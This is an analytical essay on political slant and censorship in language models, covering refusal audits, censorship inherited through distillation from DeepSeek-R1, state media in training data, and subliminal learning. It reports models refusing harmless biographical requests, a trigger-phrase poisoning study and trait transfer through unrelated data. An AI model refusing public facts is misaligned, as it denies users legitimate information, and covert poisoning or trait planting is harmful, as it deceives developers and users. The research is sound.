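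In disputes between the United States and China, the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American view 71 per cent of the time. It chose the American view over the Soviet one 64 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5 most often rated the American and Chinese views equally correct in disputes between the two countries, but it chose the American view more often (31 per cent) than the Chinese one (21 per cent).

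GigaChat chose the American view over the Chinese one 71 per cent of the time, but only 14 per cent when the researchers told it which country held each view. Its choice of "both" rose from 14 to 62 per cent. It may therefore have preferred the wording of the American views, and language models had drafted some of that wording. These figures come from only 14 events, each run three times.

The same study tested two instructions that a product company might put in a system prompt. Asking the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes had little effect. Telling them to answer as a Chinese patriot made all four choose the Chinese view at least 93 per cent of the time. Companies that build on a model can apparently add a political slant much more easily than they can remove one.

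A model's country of origin was also a poor guide to its score on a benchmark about Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in English and Traditional Chinese. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten in both languages. Mistral Large 3, the only European model, passed four in Chinese and three in English. Grok 3 and the Chinese model MiniMax M2 got identical scores, five in Chinese and six in English. The other five Chinese models did worse, and two of them passed none.

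Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the benchmark's pass criteria reflect Taiwan's official position. An answer must acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and must not contain phrases such as "One China principle". An answer that accurately explained Beijing's claim and attributed it to Beijing could therefore fail for using the claim's usual name. Most governments don't formally recognise Taiwan as a state, so a careful summary of their policies might fail too. The benchmark measures agreement with Taipei's position, which is useful for a Taiwanese buyer, but a model with a low score doesn't necessarily repeat Beijing's position.

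Ko's conclusions about language go further than the data. Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models differ between Chinese and English, but the paper's results show different scores for only 12. Ko also suggests that Chinese developers may have tuned their models to spread propaganda abroad, because several did worse in English. The gap is a single question for Qwen 2.5 and Kimi, and MiniMax did better in English. Only DeepSeek Chat has a large gap, five passes against one. Its four changed answers all moved in the same direction, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. The Chinese prompts used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan, so they may have steered the models towards Taiwanese sources.

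### What counts as neutral

Each of these audits needs a reference point for measuring slant. Ko uses the position of one government, while the designers of political questionnaires choose their own centre. Buyl and colleagues argue that no neutral point exists, because people's idea of neutrality depends on their culture and ideology. They draw on the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, and on Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy needs open competition between opposing views. They conclude that regulators should require transparency about design choices and prevent monopolies rather than impose a legal duty of neutrality, which would let whoever defines neutrality suppress other views.

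This is persuasive for value judgements but much less so for facts. Whether Edward Snowden deserves praise depends on how one weighs privacy against state secrecy, and a model that gives a lukewarm answer has also taken a position. But troops did fire on protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a model that denies it is wrong whatever the reader's ideology or country.

Competition between models helps only if users know which model they are using. Someone who picks a Saudi or Russian assistant for its local outlook may be using a product built on a French or American model.

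Researchers can avoid much of the problem with comparisons that need no neutral point. They can give two models the same prompt, as Lim and Röttger did, or give one model two versions of a story with the countries swapped.

### Where the slant of Western models comes from

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chat models 11 political questionnaires, ten times each. Most of the questionnaires placed the models left of centre, but one, the Nolan Test, rated most of them centrist. On the Political Compass, whose two scales run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.7 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones. Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compared models' predicted votes with real ones. According to Ko's summary, the models leaned left or centrist in the Dutch, Norwegian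 and Spanish parliaments and were biased against right-wing conservative parties.

Many developers publish both a chat model and an earlier version that has had only pretraining. If the slant comes from post-training rather than from the pretraining text, a company could avoid much of it by building on the earlier version and doing its own post-training.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) showed in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* that training text alone can produce a political slant. They continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right. The models generally shifted towards the politics of the text. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were small, and more partisan text or longer training didn't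 push the scores to the extremes.

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the altered RoBERTa models to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same task data for each. On hate speech against Black people, the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 and the one trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9. On misinformation, left-leaning models were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with left-wing ones, and right-leaning models did the opposite. Although the differences in hate speech detection were mostly one to two points, the results are direct evidence that moderation filters can inherit political slant from the models they are built on. Few people would think to test a moderation filter for slant, since it produces only labels.

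Other studies point more towards post-training. Rozado also gave the questionnaires to five pretrained-only versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2, and they didn't lean left. But such models are bad at answering questions, and about 42 per cent of their replies were unusable, so Rozado rightly calls the result inconclusive. According to *Personality testing of large language models*, a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found a liberal lean that was especially pronounced in models trained on human feedback.

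*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the pretrained-only and chat versions of seven small models, three Western and four Chinese. Each prompt described a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which acted more justifiably, A or B. Bladon and Bent avoided the problem of unusable replies by measuring the probability the model assigned to each letter. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which side acted less justifiably, so that a habit of choosing "A" or of blaming the aggressor would cancel out.

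The pretrained-only version of Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China. In the chat version, the odds favoured China by about 18 to 1. After post-training, all three Western models moved against China, and all the Chinese models except 01.AI's Yi moved towards it, three out of four. Chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided one time in eight, so the pattern across companies is only suggestive. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

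The paper's title needs further qualification. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that chat versions may just be better at expressing a preference that pretraining had already created. Mistral's pretrained-only version put almost no probability on either letter, so its score means little. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country. The 18 to 1 figure describes Qwen's immediate choice, which may differ a lot from the answers users read.

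These findings are compatible with those of Feng and colleagues. Partisan text can shift a model's political slant, but ordinary pretraining mixes text from all sides, and post-training then favors one tone and viewpoint among those the model has learned. Building on a model that has only been pretrained therefore probably reduces the inherited slant, though nobody in these studies built a product that way and measured the result.

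Companies can also change the slant of a finished chat model. Rozado moved models to chosen positions on the political spectrum by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of political text. A system prompt changes the slant less. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, the odds in China's favour on the "more justifiably" question fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1.

### Safety refusals and state censorship

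Western models also refuse some political questions, so one could object that "censorship" is just a hostile name for what American companies call safety. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for judging that objection. It analyses how 14 models described 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers, mostly using answers that Buyl and colleagues had collected. It counts refusals and omissions as censorship whether or not anyone intended them, because outsiders usually can't establish intent.

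The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused to answer most often in Russian and on questions about people born in Russia. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites have information on the topic and linked to a search page. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often on questions about people from the United States and other developed countries. From the outside, this pattern looks much like the Russian models' refusals about Russian politicians.

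China's Interim Measures require companies to uphold a list of official values. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but prescribes no such list. This difference matters in practice, because Google can relax its filter when customers complain, while Baidu can't decide to discuss Tiananmen. But a refusal alone doesn't show whether a law caused it. The legal difference also doesn't settle what causes the Russian refusals, which Noels and colleagues don't trace to any law.

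Another reply is to judge a refusal by what it withholds. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent withholds instructions that could kill people, while DeepSeek's refusal to tell Noels and colleagues who Liu Xiaobo was withheld a Nobel laureate's biography, which is public and endangers nobody. An auditor can apply this test without knowing anyone's motives. It separates the clear cases well, but it also counts against Gemini, whose filter blocked simple requests for information about well-known politicians. That seems right, because blocking a politician's biography deprives the user of the same facts whether a company does it to avoid controversy or a government demands it. Whether the law requires the block still bears on how likely it is to be lifted and whether it protects those in power.

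Omissions are harder to judge. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out praise or an accusation that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's model omitted the most, but they also wrote shorter answers. Most of the models are Western, so this standard is close to a Western consensus. The researchers warn that it may overstate omissions by non-Western models. For people born in China, the models agreed on a crime in only 9 of 57 cases, too few to say much about how Chinese models treat them.

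Whether a company building on one of these models inherits its refusals depends on where they come from. Many of Gemini's refusals were error messages from a filter that developers can largely switch off when they use the API. GigaChat often replied with a fixed text, which suggests a filter as well. YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral more often generated the wording of their refusals, which suggests that the refusals came from training, although some of these replies only stated that the model had no information about the person. Refusals that come from training pass to anyone who builds on the model's weights.

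## Tests of models fine-tuned from Chinese base models

In 2025, Ito and Takaguchi tested whether four Japanese models built on Alibaba's Qwen would refuse Chinese political questions. Two never refused, one refused or hedged on 11 per cent of the questions, and the other did so on 35.7 per cent. All three companies behind these models had used continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that method alone doesn't determine how much of Qwen's behaviour remains.

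The 300 questions came from the Chinese practice set released in August 2024. They fall into three equal groups: overthrowing the government, harming national security or the country's image, and separatism. Ito and Takaguchi asked 25 open models the questions in simplified Chinese, told each model to answer in Chinese, and cut the answers off at 100 tokens (words or fragments of words). They then used a keyword search to count refusals and reservations in the 7,500 answers.

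| Models | Average rate of refusal or reservation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% | 0% | 67.0% |
| 4 Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 11.7% | 0% | 35.7% |
| 4 versions of Meta's Llama | 5.8% | 0% | 21.3% |

### How much of the refusal rate survives

Ito and Takaguchi don't calculate what share of the censorship the derivatives kept. Their averages allow a rough estimate, which is not theirs, if one treats the Llama rate as the level to expect without Chinese political training:

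share retained = (derivative − Western) ÷ (Chinese − Western)

This gives (11.7 − 5.8) ÷ (40.7 − 5.8), or about 17 per cent, for the average derivative and (35.7 − 5.8) ÷ (40.7 − 5.8), or about 86 per cent, for the highest-scoring one.

These figures are only indicative because Ito and Takaguchi withhold the derivatives' names, so nobody can compare a derivative with its own base. All four started from some version of Qwen, but the nine Qwen models tested scored anywhere from 29.7 to 67 per cent. The highest-scoring derivative kept about 77 per cent of the gap if it started from Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored 44.7 per cent, but only about 51 per cent if it started from the older Qwen 14B, which scored 64.7 per cent.

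The Western figure also depends almost entirely on one model, Llama 2 13B. The other three Llama models averaged about half a per cent. Without Llama 2 13B, the average share retained rises from 17 to 28 per cent.

Llama 2 13B probably refused so often because many of the questions are requests for help with something dishonest, such as using false information and inflammatory rhetoric to win support for Uyghur independence. A model from any country might refuse to help with that, so some of the refusals in the test reflect ordinary safety training.

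A score of zero is ambiguous too. A model without chat training mostly continues the text it receives and hasn't been trained to apologise. The first-generation Llama models scored close to zero, and Ito and Takaguchi note that the models' answers weren't always relevant. The Japanese company rinna has published one of its Qwen derivatives both with and without instruction tuning, and Ito and Takaguchi don't specify whether the two zero-scoring derivatives were instruction-tuned. However, they read individual answers and found much less of Qwen's political character in those two, which suggests that the low scores reflect a real change.

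The keyword count also misses answers that use state framing, which both other derivatives gave. When asked about organising divisive activity within Taiwan's democratic movement, one cited the Chinese constitution and called Taiwan an inseparable part of China. The other described the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent. Neither answer, as translated, contains any of the search phrases, so both would count as normal. The estimated share retained could therefore be too low for these two models.

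A Japanese buyer may have no reason to expect such answers. Some of the 19 Japanese derivatives that Ito and Takaguchi list appear as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and its research agency NEDO.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's distilled models are easier to study because DeepSeek has disclosed how it made them. It trained four Qwen models and two Llama models of various sizes on about 800,000 samples to imitate its reasoning model R1. The Qwen base models are Chinese and the Llama ones are American. If only the distilled Qwen models censor, the censorship probably comes from the base models. If the distilled Llama models also censor but the original Llama models don't, it probably comes from R1.

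In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) built a set of 10,030 English prompts to test this. They drew sensitive topics from 1,965 censored articles archived by China Digital Times, then gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o or OpenAI's o3-mini flagged as unsafe and, of the rest, kept only those that R1 censored.

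Their definition of censorship is broader than Ito and Takaguchi's because it covers both refusals and stock answers that praise China or repeat its position without addressing the question. Stock answers made up 97 per cent of R1's censored replies, and a keyword search for apologies would have missed almost all of them.

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested three of the same students on 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. They counted how often a model refused and how often it answered without reasoning first. The two studies produced very different figures.

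| Student model | Censored, Naseh and colleagues | Refused, Cyberey and Evans | Skipped reasoning, Cyberey and Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.26% | 25% | 60% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29% | 32% | 75% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.29% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 32B | 0.30% | 44% | 75% |
| Llama 8B | 0.25% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 70B | 0.15% | not tested | not tested |

In Naseh and colleagues' test, the base family made almost no difference. The Qwen 7B student censored about 29 of the 10,030 prompts and the Llama 8B student about 25. The Llama 70B student censored about 15, but these counts are too small for the difference to be strong evidence. The Llama students censored only slightly fewer prompts than the Qwen ones even though the screening favoured Llama by removing prompts that a Llama model flagged.

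Most of the few censored answers concerned Tiananmen Square. Naseh and colleagues think some censored samples may have slipped into DeepSeek's distillation data.

### Why the two tests disagree

The same Qwen 32B student censored 0.3 per cent of one set of prompts and refused 44 per cent of the other, used by Cyberey and Evans, partly because many of their prompts ask for something harmful. Most of their prompts come from a public collection on topics sensitive to the Party. Naseh and colleagues examined what appears to be the same collection and rejected it for their own study because o3-mini, an American model, censored about 83 per cent of it.

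Harmful requests can't explain the whole gap, however, because something about Chinese politics also made the students refuse or skip their reasoning. Cyberey and Evans gave them 513 harmful prompts with no connection to China, and all three refused these less often than the politically sensitive ones. The students skipped their reasoning on at most about 5 per cent of the harmful prompts, compared with 60 to 75 per cent of the sensitive ones.

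How the researchers started each answer probably matters too. R1 and its student models put their reasoning after a special marker. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after that marker, which makes the model reason before it answers. Cyberey and Evans left the line break out, so the model could skip the reasoning. In Naseh and colleagues' test, nearly all of the few censored answers contained some reasoning, which suggests that their set-up led the models to reason almost every time. If answers without reasoning are censored more often, this difference alone could account for much of the gap between the two studies' results. Neither study tested this explanation, but a company could check it in an afternoon by running the same prompts with and without the line break.

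In between a third and 44 per cent of their answers to sensitive prompts, the students skipped the reasoning but did not refuse. Cyberey and Evans found that such answers often followed the Chinese government's values. Counting these answers with the refusals would put the censorship rate well above half for the two larger students, although not every answer without reasoning was slanted.

Qiu and colleagues noticed a similar discrepancy. The full R1 left only a few of their topics unanswered, but an earlier study had reported a much higher censorship rate for the Qwen students. Qiu's team suggests that the students have stricter moderation. This seems doubtful as a general explanation, because the same students rarely censored Naseh and colleagues' prompts. It seems at least as likely that the studies counted different things.

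Hosting can produce the same kind of difference without any retraining. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two deployments of R1 on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek's version diverged clearly from a set of mostly Western models, while the version on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, did not. On sensitive American topics, the two were nearly indistinguishable. A researcher who tested R1 on DeepSeek's servers and a derivative on AWS could easily attribute an improvement to the derivative's training when it came from the host.

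### Llama before and after distillation

The clearest evidence that a teacher model can pass on censorship comes from comparing Llama-3.3-70B with the student that DeepSeek made from it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for the topics each model refuses to discuss, without starting from a fixed list.

Their method uses prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer for it. They ask about a sensitive topic and start the reply with something like "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list, and each new item starts another round. To check an item, they have the model write six requests about it and then try to answer them. The item counts as forbidden if the model fails to write or answer at least half of them. The method recovered about five in six of the topics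 that Tulu 3, a model whose developers have published its safety training data, had learned to refuse.

Llama-3.3-70B answered requests in every group of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights, protests and censorship. The student model that DeepSeek trained from it refused requests in all of these groups. Both models refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm. Since the American base model answers the political questions, the student must have acquired its political refusals during DeepSeek's training, most likely from R1's answers.

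The student also refused some topics that Llama answered and that have little to do with China, such as academic dishonesty and environmental destruction. DeepSeek's training therefore seems to have made the model more cautious in general, as well as teaching it Chinese political limits. Rager and colleagues say they can't tell whether a developer intended a refusal or it arose by accident from the training data.

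This is the same Llama student that censored only about 15 of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts. The two results are compatible because Rager and colleagues searched for topics that could trigger refusals, while Naseh and colleagues measured how often a fixed set of prompts triggered them. In nearly all the refusals Rager and colleagues collected, the model also skipped its reasoning, as in Cyberey and Evans's test. The student evidently learned to censor but is much more likely to do so under some settings than others.

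*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) found little sign of R1's stock answers in a Llama model distilled from R1. R1's most biased replies were ready-made nationalistic answers about China, while the Llama model's mostly came in response to prompts that were already partisan, as did those of OpenAI's o1 and two Claude models. Even so, DeepSeek's three models, including the distilled Llama, had the three highest average bias scores.

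### How few examples it takes

Naseh and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test how easily distillation data passes on censorship. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model, on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 of these answers in the data, the model censored its answers to 82 per cent of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 191 out of 200 (95.5 per cent). When the researchers used 10 identical refusals in place of R1's stock answers, the rate was 98.5 per cent.

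The censorship also spread to sensitive topics other than Taiwan, while scores on mathematics and science benchmarks stayed about the same, so a company that checked only those benchmarks would not notice the censorship. Ten examples are about 1 per cent of the training data, so a model distilled from a censored one could become censored through a few political questions left in by accident.

But the student in this experiment was a Chinese chat model. Alibaba may already have trained it to give the official answer on Taiwan, in which case the ten examples only reinforced earlier training. An American base model might need more examples. The researchers didn't test this by repeating the experiment with Llama.

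R1's history suggests that further training can add censorship as well as remove it. DeepSeek built R1 on its general model, DeepSeek-V3, which censored only about 13 per cent of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues had selected because R1 censored them. Selecting prompts this way exaggerates the difference between the models, but R1 also censored more than 90 per cent of newly written questions in 86 of 96 sensitive categories, so it is probably much stricter than V3.

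### Language and the choice of test questions

Ito and Takaguchi asked their questions in Chinese, but most customers of a Japanese model write in Japanese. Results for R1 suggest that the language of a prompt affects censorship. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. They didn't test Japanese. If Qwen's derivatives behave similarly, Japanese users may meet less censorship than Ito and Takaguchi found in Chinese.

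An older test of Qwen 2 seems to contradict this. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, published on Hugging Face in 2024, found that the model refused far fewer questions in Chinese than in English. But its author translated only questions that the model reliably refused in English, which would make the model look more permissive in Chinese even if it refused equally often in both languages. The same problem affects R1's figures for Korean and Farsi, because Naseh and colleagues chose their prompts by R1's behaviour in English. However, they selected the Chinese prompts the same way, and the rate in Chinese barely fell, so the large drops in Korean and Farsi are probably real.

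### Which further training seems to weaken censorship

A company can avoid some censorship by choosing an earlier version of the base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the activations of the pretrained-only and chat versions of Qwen2.5. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. The researchers trained the pretrained-only model to reproduce the chat model's activations on harmless text. The two models' activations then also matched on other kinds of prompt, but they still differed widely on sensitive Chinese political topics.

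This fits the view that Alibaba added the political sensitivity in post-training, although the comparison can't show whether the company did so on purpose. The result also matches Bladon and Bent's finding that only the chat version of Qwen 2.5 favoured China in disputes with other countries.

Japanese developers start from both chat models and models without post-training. The Swallow team (2026) says it built Qwen3 Swallow 8B from the version of Qwen3 without post-training, while Ito and Takaguchi list a model by the company ABEJA that starts from the chat version of Qwen2.5. This difference could explain why two of Ito and Takaguchi's four derivatives scored zero and one scored 35.7 per cent, but this is a guess because the names of the scored models are withheld.

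Continued pretraining on Japanese text may also weaken refusals, but the evidence is limited. All four derivatives had this training, and on average they refused or hedged much less often than Qwen, but one still did so on more than a third of the questions. Later fine-tuning on new chat examples, written by people in Japan or generated by an American model, might well change refusals more than the Japanese text does.

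Training a model on political questions is a more direct way to change its answers to them. The Japanese developer Sakana AI built its Namazu model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, adapted it to Japanese, and tuned it to reduce refusals and bias. On the company's own test of whether answers avoid favouring one country's values, Kimi scored 34.1 per cent and Namazu scored 56.3 per cent. Sakana AI also sells the model, and its announcement doesn't separate the effect of the Japanese data from that of the tuning against bias.

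Some developers don't name the base model that testers would need for a before-and-after comparison. Rakuten says its Japanese model Rakuten AI 3.0 draws on "the best from the open-source community", but doesn't name a model in that description. Rakuten AI 3.0 has 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, but that isn't enough to establish which model testers should compare it with.

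Even when the base is known, comparing it with the finished derivative can't isolate the cause of a difference in their answers, because the two models differ in their training text, chat examples and often recommended settings. Separating these effects would require training several copies of one base, changing a single ingredient each time, or testing the copies that developers already save between training stages. Putting Ito and Takaguchi's 300 questions to each saved copy, in Japanese as well as Chinese, would show at which stage the refusals weaken.

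## Experiments on whether training data passes on political slant

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text can change a model's political answers. In one of the six studies in their *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*, they trained an American model on Chinese news that the government had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time.

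### Chinese state media in open training data

Waight and colleagues first checked whether text of this kind reaches ordinary training sets. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for long stretches of the same wording. CulturaX is an open dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

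About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the average rate. For pages that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent. It was highest for pages about the Party's plenums, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website.

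Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep nearly nine in ten of the matches. But a match shows only shared wording, so a foreign article that quotes a script at length to criticise it could also match.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that both companies' models were trained on such text, though it doesn't show how much of it.

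### Training Llama on state news

For the training experiment, Waight and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and dates, that the government had not scripted
- a random sample of CulturaX that left out both kinds

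Each version then got the same kind of English-language post-training. The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China and compared their answers with those of the original.

All three sets made the model more favourable to China's government, and the scripted news had the strongest effect. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 random web documents. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles called China a hybrid. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

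The differences between the three versions are more informative than the 80 per cent figure. Random Chinese web text also raised the score, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. Even that text reflects state influence, because censors remove critical pages from the Chinese web. But scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones about the same events, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. Official scripts repeat set phrases, and Waight and colleagues think this makes them easy for a model to pick up.

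The 80 per cent figure also measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers had all become slightly more favourable would score higher.

The effect is probably smaller in real training than in the experiment. In this phase, Llama was trained only on state news, whereas fewer than one in fifty Chinese documents in CulturaX match state news. If a model has little ability in Chinese, its Chinese answers are also likely to be easy to shift. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge they can't know how closely either version resembles how companies train their models.

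The effect spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, matching the order of how many written fragments each language shares with simplified Chinese. A Taiwanese or Japanese company's product could therefore pick up Beijing's framing if the company trained an American base model on Chinese web text.

### The same question in Chinese and English

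Only OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain their models on different text, so Waight and colleagues asked the models the same questions in Chinese and in English. They reasoned that a model draws more on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, both translated into the same language, without knowing which language each prompt had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China, and about half the time, as expected by chance, on questions about other subjects.

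With a language model as judge, the figure was 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for the larger GPT-4o. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern, with 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The gap also appeared when the researchers used questions people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These results are for old models, but the researchers have since tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Model Audit*, on the project's website, reports that all nine still answer more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The new figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones because the researchers now leave out any question that a model refused in either language, which removes 23.8 per cent of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5 per cent for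 DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also replaced the single judge with a panel of six models, four of which are among the nine being tested.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why the gap between a model's Chinese and English answers is a poor measure of slant. In a direct comparison between models, it was the most pro-China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. But judges preferred its Chinese answers on China to its English ones only 59 per cent of the time, so a buyer who looked only at the language gap would rank it among the safer choices. The gap is small because its English answers already describe China's system as "whole-process people's democracy".

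The language gap is also weaker evidence about causes than the Llama experiment. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, even without state instruction, and a model would learn that too. Companies might also post-train their models differently for each language. Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on the training data best explains the results taken together.

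Their last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their national language. Models described governments with little press freedom more favourably in the country's own language than in English. For countries with a free press, the difference was small or reversed. The result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ in other ways, such as how much web text exists in their languages. But the pattern held when the comparison language was Chinese or Spanish instead of English.

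Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, similarly warn that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to align with the state. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports early evidence of Russian state-adjacent propaganda in AI training data. A company can block a propaganda site from its product's web search but, as DFRLab points out, has no such remedy once the text is in the training data. DFRLab cites an October 2025 study by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. That result is weak evidence about propaganda, though, because the documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than a political view.

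### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Waight and colleagues' training text was about politics, so it is easy to see how it could change a model's political answers. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

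1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it to love cats.
2. They have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the requests and the teacher's answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

After training, the student names the teacher's favourite animal more often than before, although the training data contained only numbers. If political slant were passed on the same way, a company that trained its product on mathematics exercises written by a Chinese model could end up with a censored product, and searching the exercises for political content would find nothing.

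The effect depends heavily on whether the teacher and student started from the same weights. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that students inherit a trait from unrelated data as long as they share a base model with the teacher. Their 2025 paper includes a theorem that explains why.

Let θ be the starting weights and f(θ) the model's outputs on some set of prompts, written as a long list of numbers. If the weights change by a small amount d, the outputs change by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each weight affects each output. Let T measure how far the model is from having the trait, so that a lower T means a stronger liking for cats. The teacher takes one small training step, of size ε, in the direction v that lowers T fastest. Its outputs on the prompts become:

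f(θ + εv) ≈ f(θ) + εJv

The student starts from the same θ and takes a step of size η to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. The difference it has to close is εJv. If training minimises the squared difference, the student's weights change by:

d = ηε JᵀJv

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Because v is the direction that lowers T fastest, the effect of this change on the trait is:

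change in T ≈ −v·d = −ηε |Jv|²

A square can't be negative, so T falls or stays the same. Training on prompts about any topic moves the student towards the trait, as long as acquiring the trait changed the teacher's outputs on those prompts at all.

Now suppose that the student starts from different weights. It has its own matrix K and its own direction w that lowers T fastest. The teacher's trait still adds εJv to the outputs that the student imitates, but the effect of that addition on the student's trait is now:

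change in T ≈ −ηε (Kw)·(Jv)

Jv describes how a love of cats changes the teacher's number sequences, and Kw describes how it would change the student's. If the two models are unrelated, there is no reason for these changes to resemble each other, so their product could be positive, negative or close to zero. The student also learns the teacher's general way of writing, which usually changes it much more than any trace of the trait does.

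The theorem covers only the direction of one very small training step. It doesn't show that a student trained for thousands of steps will acquire a noticeable amount of the trait.

### How strong subliminal learning is

Experiments have found the effect in several models, but it depends heavily on how the models are trained and prompted. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). That paper argues that the effect in open models depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. According to a summary of the findings in *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an article by the security company Penligent, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and it varied strongly with whether training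 and testing used the same system prompt or chat format.

This is consistent with the theorem, because an effect can exist in principle and be too small to measure. It also offers little reassurance to the many companies that use LoRA because it is cheap.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in the teacher's answers, or paraphrasing its text, destroys the signal. A company might therefore remove such hidden traits by having a different model rewrite its training data. Rewriting would do much less against open propaganda, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

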